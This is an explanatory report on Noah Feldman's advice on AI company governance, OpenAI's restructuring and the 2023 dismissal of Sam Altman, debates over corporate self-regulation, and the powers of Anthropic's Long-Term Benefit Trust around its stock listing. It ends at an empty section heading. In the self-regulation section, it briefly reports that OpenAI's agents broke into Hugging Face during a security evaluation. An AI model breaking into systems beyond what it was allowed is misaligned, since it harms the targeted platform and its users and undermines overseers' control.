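# Noah Feldman on the corporate structure of AI companies and OpenAI's restructuring

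## The legal forms of AI companies and Feldman's part in designing one

Noah Feldman is a professor of constitutional law at Harvard University and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He also advises companies on governance, and he helped the AI developer Anthropic work out its own. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both raise money from investors, and both say that they will develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Those aims can conflict, and each company chose an unusual legal form to deal with that. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic is also a PBC.

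### Feldman's work for Anthropic

Feldman worked on constitutions for states before he worked on governance for companies. According to his Harvard Law School faculty profile, he was senior constitutional adviser in 2003 to the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government in Iraq. He then advised members of the Iraqi Governing Council on an interim constitution. He founded his consultancy, Ethical Compass Advisors, in 2021, according to his speakers' bureau, APB Speakers. His co-founder, Seth Berman, is a former prosecutor who specialised in cybercrime. Their clients have included eBay and Facebook. Feldman conceived Facebook's Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post.

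*Time* identified Feldman as an outside consultant to Anthropic during "the earliest stages of its governance structure". In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the trust they drafted, whose trustees elect a share of Anthropic's directors. They confirm in an endnote that they and the company "worked closely" with Feldman and Berman. Neither account attributes specific features to Feldman, so it is safer to call him one of the advisers on the design than its author. In an undated webinar, Bolster's *Ethics in the Age of AI*, Berman said some clients were "really trying to hack the corporate form", for instance by creating a voter who would vote the company's shares for the good of humanity and not for profit. He named no client, but Anthropic's trust comes close to that description.

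Feldman advised Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, on its corporate structure, so he has some stake in that structure's reputation. When he praises it, he is praising work he contributed to, and any failure of OpenAI's structure makes Anthropic's look better. He has also appeared with two of the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust in a webinar on the governance of AI companies that their firm, Wilson Sonsini, arranged. He has made no known public statement on OpenAI's restructuring, and his work for Anthropic does not show what he thinks of it.

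### Four questions to ask of a company

Much of the difference between these legal forms lies in who elects the directors, who gets the profit, to whom the directors owe their fiduciary duty, and who can sue if they neglect it. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a person or purpose.

In an ordinary startup, the answer to all four questions is, broadly, the stockholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms reduce their risk by insisting on board seats when they buy shares, and that a group of these firms often holds most of the votes. They can then influence who is hired and fired as senior managers, and even whether the company is sold. OpenAI and Anthropic have used forms that depart from this pattern to different degrees.

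| | Nonprofit corporation | Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | At OpenAI, the sitting directors | No separate election: the nonprofit's board is in charge | Stockholders with voting shares |
| Whom do they owe duties to? | The nonprofit and its charitable purpose | The nonprofit's mission, ahead of investors | The corporation and its stockholders, while balancing three interests |
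| Who gets the profit? | Nobody: it stays with the purpose | Investors and staff up to a ceiling, then the nonprofit | Stockholders |
| Who can sue over the mission? | The state attorney general | The attorney general, by way of the nonprofit | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

### The nonprofit

A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its assets must serve its stated charitable purpose. It may earn money but may not distribute it as profit. Even if it dissolves, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use.

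When an organisation has no owners, a purpose such as benefiting humanity is hard to enforce because no particular person has both the standing and the incentive to go to court. State law gives that job to the attorney general, who acts for the public. OpenAI answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it held its charitable assets. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both officials from legal scholars, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, opposed the company's restructuring plans.

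What an attorney general can enforce depends on how OpenAI's purpose is worded, and sources quote two different wordings. The nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, quote a certificate of incorporation under which OpenAI exists to provide for "research, development and distribution" of AI technology that will benefit the public. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* quotes a purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Developing the technology is itself the purpose under the first wording but only a means under the second. *Not for Private Gain* relies on this distinction to argue that OpenAI may have to give up building AGI if that would serve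 humanity better.

The attorney general also needs money and staff to use this power. Aprill and colleagues doubted that state and federal regulators, with their depleted budgets, could intervene effectively against incentives as large as those at OpenAI.

### The capped-profit company

Donors gave the nonprofit about $130 million. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. It set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, and called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a financial claim but no control. The general partner, a company wholly owned by the nonprofit, ran the business. It also managed a second subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board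 thus governed the whole group.

Each investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. The operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might diverge, including decisions about payouts.

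OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion went to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor kept it all. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most lucrative investments ever made. Its founders had that outcome in mind, since they expected success to create far more value than they would owe to investors and staff.

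OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner, so the 100-fold cap did not apply to everyone, and it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported in July that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to Time, Microsoft's deal by 2024 entitled it to 49 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion.

The attorneys general had no direct authority over the for-profit company, but they could reach it through the nonprofit. In a May 2025 update, Not for Private Gain attributed this indirect power to two features. The company's operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit's board had full management control. An attorney general who could hold the board to its charitable duty could therefore hold the business to it as well, but only while both features remained in place.

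### The public benefit corporation

A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, governed by ordinary Delaware corporate law except where the PBC provisions differ. Stockholders elect the directors, although a company can issue classes of shares with different voting rights, as Anthropic did for its trust. The directors' duty differs from that in an ordinary corporation. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's certificate commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

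The statute sets no specific weight for each interest. It also protects directors who get the balance wrong. A decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that very few deliberate business decisions would fail.

The public cannot sue directors over the balance they strike. Under Section 365, the public benefit provisions create no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the benefit, so someone harmed by an unsafe AI system cannot claim that the directors owed them a better balance. A claim under other law, such as negligence, is a separate matter. Section 367 also limits suits over the balance to plaintiffs who together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares.

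The second threshold is far lower for a big company. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, plaintiffs must hold about $2 billion in stock, so in practice only large investors could qualify. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million is enough. A foundation or a group of concerned individuals could buy that much, although the other rules on stockholder suits would still apply to them. The difference may soon matter at Anthropic, which had filed the registration statement for a public offering by late October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

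Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, described the form to Time as "a flexibility, not a mandate". It allows but does not require a board to put safety ahead of profit, and makes it harder for stockholders to sue if the board does so. The company must report to its stockholders every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

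Courts have rarely applied these rules. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but *Not for Private Gain* says its signatories knew of no reported case as of May 2025 in which stockholders had enforced a PBC's mission. The first Delaware decision on the duties of PBC directors came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would increase their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the claims. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance the three interests, and it applied the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

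Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that such boards "should have significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped draft Anthropic's trust, and her firm advises companies on adopting the form, but their conclusion is consistent with the ruling. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained about money. Stockholders have yet to test the law with a suit claiming that a board gave too little weight to its mission.

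### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's older structure was tested in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman. It met without its chairman, Greg Brockman, and removed him from that post too. Brockman resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

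The directors had the legal power to do this. Investors had no seats on the board and, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, lacked stockholders' usual power to vote directors out. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit and its purpose, and they did not owe investors a return. Aprill and colleagues argue that the directors who dismissed Altman were fulfilling that duty, because they seemed to believe that they could no longer supervise him well enough to tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purpose.

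Staff and Microsoft nonetheless reversed the decision within five days. On Monday the 20th, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research laboratory. More than 90% of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs, and it also supplied the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on. By the 22nd, Altman was chief executive again, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, of whom only D'Angelo had served on the old board. Altman regained his board seat later.

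None of this pressure required a vote. The partnership agreements could prevent investors from overruling the board, but they could not make engineers stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Many employees also held equity in a business then worth $80 billion or more, so their letter was partly an attempt to protect their own money. A *Harvard Law Review* note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), takes the reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

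In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the directors did too much. They argue that the dismissal almost wiped out the investors and set back the mission, because safety-minded researchers eventually left and started ventures that could compete with OpenAI. The staff letter clearly shows the threat to investors, but the damage to the mission is harder to establish, since those researchers might have left anyway under a chief executive whom the board had failed to restrain. Fried and Reiter thank Feldman and Summers for comments on their paper, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

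The argument over blame reached a jury trial in 2026, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's suit against the company. Witnesses testified that the board had followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) cites experts who thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

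## Feldman's case for companies regulating themselves

Feldman set out his views on who should regulate AI in a Bloomberg Opinion column and in the webinar with Berman in the spring of 2023, about seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He discussed the subject again at a Harvard Business School conference in May 2024. He argued that government rules are necessary but will arrive late, so companies have to start regulating themselves without them. He did not argue on any of these occasions that self-regulation should replace government rules.

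### The options for government

In *Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated*, Feldman (2023) asked who should regulate AI before asking what the rules should be. The column, which also ran in the Star Tribune as *How to regulate AI?* (2023), covers five ways a government could act.

Feldman began with the possibility that AI threatens human survival. He cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which nearly half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. He noted that only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied, and that a quarter of those put the risk at zero. He argued that if governments came to believe in the threat, they would control AI companies much as they control nuclear weapons. The companies might stay private but work like arms manufacturers, with security-cleared staff and close supervision, or a government might nationalise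 them or ban AI research outright. He rejected the idea that the companies could grow too powerful to control, because they consist of people and governments can imprison people. He therefore thought nationalisation could deal with even the worst risk. But he said in the webinar that it would sacrifice enormous gains in efficiency, so governments will avoid it unless the danger is credible.

For lesser harms, Feldman described milder options. Criminal law can punish people who use AI for fraud or stalking, and legislators could extend it to whoever built the harmful system. Civil statutes impose fines, and some already apply to AI, so a company whose AI discriminates by race or sex may be liable. Feldman concluded that every form of government regulation has flaws, but he didn't name a particular one in either criminal law or civil statutes. An obvious one is that legislatures must define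 the wrong in advance, which is difficult when the technology changes quickly.

Congress could also create an agency for AI, comparable to the Food and Drug Administration. Feldman thought specialists might regulate such a complex field better than Congress could directly. But the industry might capture the agency, especially if the only people qualified to regulate AI came from AI companies. Opponents of the industry, such as workers afraid for their jobs, could also lobby the agency. Agencies also bring bureaucracy and waste.

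The lightest option was liability after the fact. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires makers and sellers to take reasonable care and lets the people they harm sue if they do not. No official tells a company beforehand what to do. The company weighs the cost of precautions against the harm it can foresee, and a court later reviews that judgment, sometimes imposing damages large enough to put it out of business. Feldman saw this uncertainty as both the beauty of the system and its most infuriating aspect. Investors must price the risk of a lawsuit into every investment, while bankruptcy law and limited liability protect them from part of the loss. That protection also weakens the deterrent, though Feldman did not pursue the point. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from taking a small risk of a catastrophe that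 would cost far more than the company is worth.

Feldman left self-regulation for "a future column". He disclosed that he advised several companies involved in AI but named only Meta, Facebook's parent company.

### Companies as their own first regulators

In the webinar, which Bolster held in March 2023, Feldman said he thought a new agency was likely but would come too late to help in "this wild west period". Congress would have to set it up, and the agency would then have to recruit experts and invite public comment on its proposed rules. Until then, the only controls would be lawsuits and whatever rules companies imposed on themselves.

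Feldman expected the lawsuits to be a serious threat. He said that when railways brought new kinds of accident in the nineteenth century, courts held the railway companies responsible for far more than they would have held the owner of a toll road. He predicted that courts would likewise treat what an AI system did as the conduct of the company that deployed it. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to act early. "You have to think of yourself as your own regulator in the first instance," he told the audience, according to Bolster's transcript.

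Feldman advised companies to find, before adopting AI, the points at which their staff exercise judgment, among themselves or with customers, and work out what AI will change at each. If something goes wrong, a company should disclose the failure, explain what it will do differently and why, and state principles against which outsiders can measure it. Feldman also borrowed the separation of powers from constitutional law. When the person best placed to achieve a goal has an incentive to go about it badly, the company can give someone with different incentives the job of counteracting that person.

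Most of this advice was for businesses that use AI, such as online shops and software firms, and it fits them better than it fits the developers of the most advanced systems. A shop whose chatbot misleads customers can expect those customers to sue or leave, but a developer's system might injure people who never dealt with the company and cannot easily trace the harm to it, so the developer has less to fear from them.

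In May 2024 Feldman put more weight on transparency. Harvard Magazine's *Proactive AI Policy* reports that he advised companies to disclose what goes wrong and keep good internal records of it, because governments would eventually require this and every regulatory regime so far had relied on it. But a company that admits a failure may give evidence to the people who will sue it. To address this, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who spoke at the same conference, suggested that the law could cap the damages a company would have to pay if it came forward about conduct that was dubious but not clearly illegal.

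By then Feldman thought the new agency he had considered probable in 2023 was unlikely, because existing "regulatory agencies won't just hand over their authority". He expected each of them to take over the part of AI closest to its own field. So far this forecast has held up better than his earlier one. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that the federal government still relies on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they call on Congress to establish an expert agency.

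### The Oversight Board as a precedent

Feldman had already persuaded Facebook to accept an outside check. In an account quoted in NextDraft's *Social Order*, he recalled that the idea came to him on a bicycle ride: "Facebook needs a Supreme Court." He wrote a memo proposing that social media companies create "quasi-legal systems" to settle difficult questions of free speech, and gave it to Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer. He pitched the idea to the company in January 2018, according to Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role in creation of Facebook's content oversight board*. Douek (2019), in *Facebook's Oversight Board*, recounts that in November of that year the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised users an independent body to hear their appeals, with decisions that would be "transparent and binding".

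Feldman wanted an independent body because companies yield to pressure. He told PBS that a profit-making company tends to listen when people lobby for the removal of a post. Outside reviewers would have no profit motive and could protect free expression.

Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, but the Board can only make recommendations on broader policy. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part.

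Accountable Tech's *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020) dismissed the Board as a talking point and complained of missed deadlines, a narrowed remit and compromised independence. The Board has since shown that it can decide cases. The complaint about its remit is harder to dismiss, because its binding power still covers only individual posts.

Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless think AI companies should copy much of the model. They propose independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. The company could not withdraw the funding or remove members without cause, and would have to respond in public even to recommendations.

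The Oversight Board is quite different from a body that elects directors, such as Anthropic's trust. The Board reviews decisions the company has already made against published standards and international human rights law, and explains its conclusions. An electing body chooses directors and leaves the decisions to them. It can influence the whole business, because directors oversee all of it, but it does not overturn particular decisions or issue reasoned rulings that outsiders can check.

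The stakes are also higher for AI companies. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, and a wrong decision by the Board usually does little damage. Holding back a new AI model could cost its developer a great deal of revenue, and releasing a dangerous one could cause harm that no later ruling would undo. Meta's compliance with rulings on individual posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey an outside body when doing so would cost it much more.

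### Whether a company can bind itself

Feldman did not present his case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction from his remarks in 2023 and 2024:

1. Governments will take years to make and enforce rules suited to AI.
2. AI may cause serious harm before they do.
3. A company can bind itself in the meantime, through internal checks or outside bodies.
4. Companies should therefore bind themselves now.

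Slow progress in Congress supports the first premise. The second has looked stronger since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Critics have focused on the third.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman. In a 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by Time, they praised companies' efforts to develop AI responsibly. But without external oversight, they wrote, self-regulation would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They knew this from experience, but they also had an interest in blaming the structure rather than how they had used it. Still, Altman's return is a real problem for the third premise, since OpenAI's formal limits on itself were about as strict as a company can adopt.

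Competition also discourages companies from regulating themselves. A company that delays a product for safety bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals carry on and may take its customers. An essay in Lawfare calls this a collective action problem and proposes an industry body that makes rules for all its members under federal supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American brokers. A forum post, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, makes a similar proposal and cites Anthropic as an example of the problem, saying that it abandoned an industry-leading safety guarantee for new models because of competition. A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive is not binding in the sense that Feldman's argument requires.

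Industry-wide promises have had the same weakness. In July 2023 Meta, Google and other companies made voluntary safety commitments. Anita Lynch, a board member for Nasdaq's US exchanges, told the Harvard conference that no "hard gating factors" held the companies to them. Even a City Journal article defending self-regulation says that it requires companies to collaborate and that the AI industry is "wired for competition".

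Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, told Time that Anthropic had done a good job and that its structure was better than OpenAI's. But he did not think any corporate structure was adequate for governing AI, and he called such structures "extremely illegitimate". The charge of illegitimacy would apply even if the structures worked, presumably because a few people whom the public did not choose would still be deciding matters that affect everyone.

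In the webinar, Feldman used the word differently, saying that a company could earn "a substantial amount of legitimacy" by explaining its decisions and living up to its principles over time. Doing so may regain its customers' trust, but it does not answer Colson, because someone can use power well without having any right to it.

### The need for government rules as well

Feldman and his critics agree that governments must regulate AI. He ended his column by saying that all the forms of government regulation he had described might be necessary, and that the work of sorting through them should begin at once. They disagree about what companies' own rules can contribute. The day after the column appeared, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) argued that the public did not need more self-regulation by the technology industry. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower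 Cover Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) reports that Larry Lessig, Feldman's colleague at Harvard Law School, later called for more direct government regulation because AI companies were ill-equipped to govern themselves.

Self-regulation might even delay the laws that Feldman wants. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies adopt voluntary rules partly to stave off government intervention. Feldman presents such rules as preparation for regulation, but a company can use them to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

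Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, protecting the public falls to the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027 provide some of that protection. They require developers of the most advanced AI to report "critical safety incidents", which makes some of the disclosure that Feldman recommended compulsory. It is uncertain how much these laws will reveal, because LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" that even the Hugging Face break-in triggered a duty to report.

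## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the objections to it

Feldman's case for self-regulation depends on whether a company can bind itself. Anthropic tried to do so with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he advised on. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a goal, whereas most trusts exist to benefit named people. The trustees hold a special share in Anthropic that lets them choose most of its directors.

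### Feldman's part and his assessment

In its own account, Anthropic thanks Feldman, Berman, and the trust's lawyers for "immeasurable assistance" in designing the structure and "red teaming" it, or looking for ways to defeat it. The endnote that the lawyers published in October 2023 also credits the two men, but neither text identifies which features were their idea. Anthropic had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021 and spent the next two years improving the legal design.

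In May 2024 Feldman told Time that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried anything exactly like the trust. "Even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work," he said, but a lot of thought had gone into this one and he had "great hopes that it will succeed". His caution was reasonable because the trust had just chosen its first director and had almost no record.

### How the trust works

PBC status lets Anthropic's directors weigh safety against profit, but stockholders would normally still elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic thought this would push directors to favour stockholders' financial interests. So in 2023 it created Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some directors, and gave all of it to the trust.

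Five trustees vote this stock. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reassess them.

The trust's share of the board grew from one director out of five to two and then three. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the company's certificate set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after Anthropic raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and Time reported that the trust would gain the right to a third director in November 2024. The trust was slow to use its power. Anthropic did not announce that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority until April 2026, when the board had seven seats.

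The trustees' other rights are weaker. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but the notice gives them time to act through their directors. They may also request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot themselves stop a model's release.

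Under the trust agreement, only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can sue trustees who neglect the trust's purpose. In an ordinary trust the beneficiaries could sue, but a purpose trust has none. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies a gap in this enforcement, because stockholders might sue trustees who damage the company but will presumably not sue trustees who let it make money unsafely.

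Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only before the trust can elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

Under these terms, the second route is now closed. Anthropic calls the third route a "failsafe" in case the experiment goes wrong. It requires a supermajority that rises as the trust gains power, but Fried and Reiter noted in May 2026 that the full details were not public.

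### The trust and the stock-market listing

The only original trustee still serving is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

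In early October 2026 the trust was also entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had only three directors in place: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. Stockholders had elected the other three directors, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate then in force, loops notes, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With the fourth seat empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three.

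Anthropic filed a confidential draft for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and published its registration statement on October 26. Barmann (2026) reported on November 17, in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, that the offering was set for that Thursday. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial claim |
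|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
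| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

General votes cover most stockholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold a majority of these votes, however many Class A shares the company issues. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' majority lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace the board quickly.

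The trust is meant to give outsiders power over the board, but it has also allowed an executive to help nominate directors. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

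### A dispute over a delayed model

Suppose Anthropic has listed its shares and trained a model that would earn billions of dollars in its first year. The trust has filled all four of the board seats it appoints, and those four directors outvote the other three to delay the release by six months for more safety tests. Several large stockholders object.

Stockholders could sue the directors for giving too little weight to profit. But Delaware law protects PBC directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, so a delay for documented safety reasons would very probably survive a legal challenge. Suing the trustees would be just as difficult, because the trust's purpose allows them to support directors who put safety ahead of some profit.

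The stockholders could not vote out the four directors either, because only the trust can remove them. The trustees could keep all four in office and replace any who gave in.

The remaining option is the failsafe. If enough stockholders agreed, they could take away the trust's power over the board, elect new directors and release the model. Amazon and Google could not help them, because their shares carry no vote on such matters. If the failsafe counts votes in the same way as general votes, other outside investors would have at most 49.9 percent and could not do it alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The result would then depend mainly on the founders. The trust would lose if they opposed the delay and persuaded enough employees, but if they accepted it, the objectors could do little except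 sell their shares.

A dismissal like Altman's in November 2023 would be harder at Anthropic. Even the directors chosen by the trust owe duties to stockholders, and the failsafe gives stockholders a possible remedy that OpenAI's investors lacked. Israel, the general counsel, told investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

That goes too far. A board can normally dismiss its chief executive, and the directors of a PBC may consider its mission when deciding whether to do so. They would also have to consider the cost to stockholders, which makes a sudden dismissal riskier for them but still possible. And Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

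### Too little power

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. It is meant to act against people with a great deal of money at stake, and those people can apparently abolish it. Even the possibility might deter the trustees from attempting anything those people dislike. Stein-Perlman complained that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had, because Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, and suspected that the company kept the terms private because they would look bad.

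Israel answered in Time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so could not contribute to a supermajority. This removes the two most obvious threats but doesn't establish who does have the votes. Anthropic argues that designers rarely get something like this right on the first try, so a trust that nobody could correct would also be dangerous. That is a good reason to have a failsafe, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

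The company's certificate makes the trust look stronger than Stein-Perlman feared. loops read the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no provision allowing other stockholders to override the trust. The trust's Class T stock could not be converted into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. But loops presumed that the trust agreement contained an override. That agreement was still unpublished on October 7, as was a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

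The registration statement partly answers the question of who has the votes. If Mowshowitz is right, the main threat to the trust comes from the founders rather than outside investors. This is awkward because two of the founders run the company that the trust's directors supervise. But the founders need the employees' support, and employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse it.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees would start a dispute over safety. He calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who left in 2024. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. They could still choose directors who know the field well, but they would have to rely more on others to tell them when a safety dispute was serious.

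### Too much power

Fried and Reiter describe the people who protect the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic as "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors but answer to nobody. They argue that these guardians may cause "double trouble" by doing too much, which would harm investors and also defeat the guardians' own mission. Critics usually expect the opposite, that such guardians will give in to commercial pressure.

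Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors protected the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran its operations and finances. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the board's decision had the opposite of its intended effect.

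Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the dismissal of Altman. They do not say that it will always recur, and two cases could not show that. Unilever defeated the Ben & Jerry's directors because it still controlled the business, so one could argue instead that the directors had too little power to carry out their decision. Anthropic's trustees are in a different position because they choose directors and do not make such decisions themselves.

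Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic's failsafe as a "kill switch" that may explain why the company has avoided a similar crisis. They accept that letting investors dismiss the trustees limits the damage trustees can do but also makes them less able to protect the mission. Stein-Perlman agrees, but he considers the failsafe a defect, while they see it as a safeguard for investors. A higher threshold would favour the mission over the investors, so outsiders cannot judge the balance without knowing the figure. Morley and Feldman both commented on the paper, but that does not show that either agrees with it.

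The paper also questions how much a trust at one company can achieve while its competitors have no guardians. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too, and a trust cannot solve that problem by choosing better directors.

### Pressure from staff and partners

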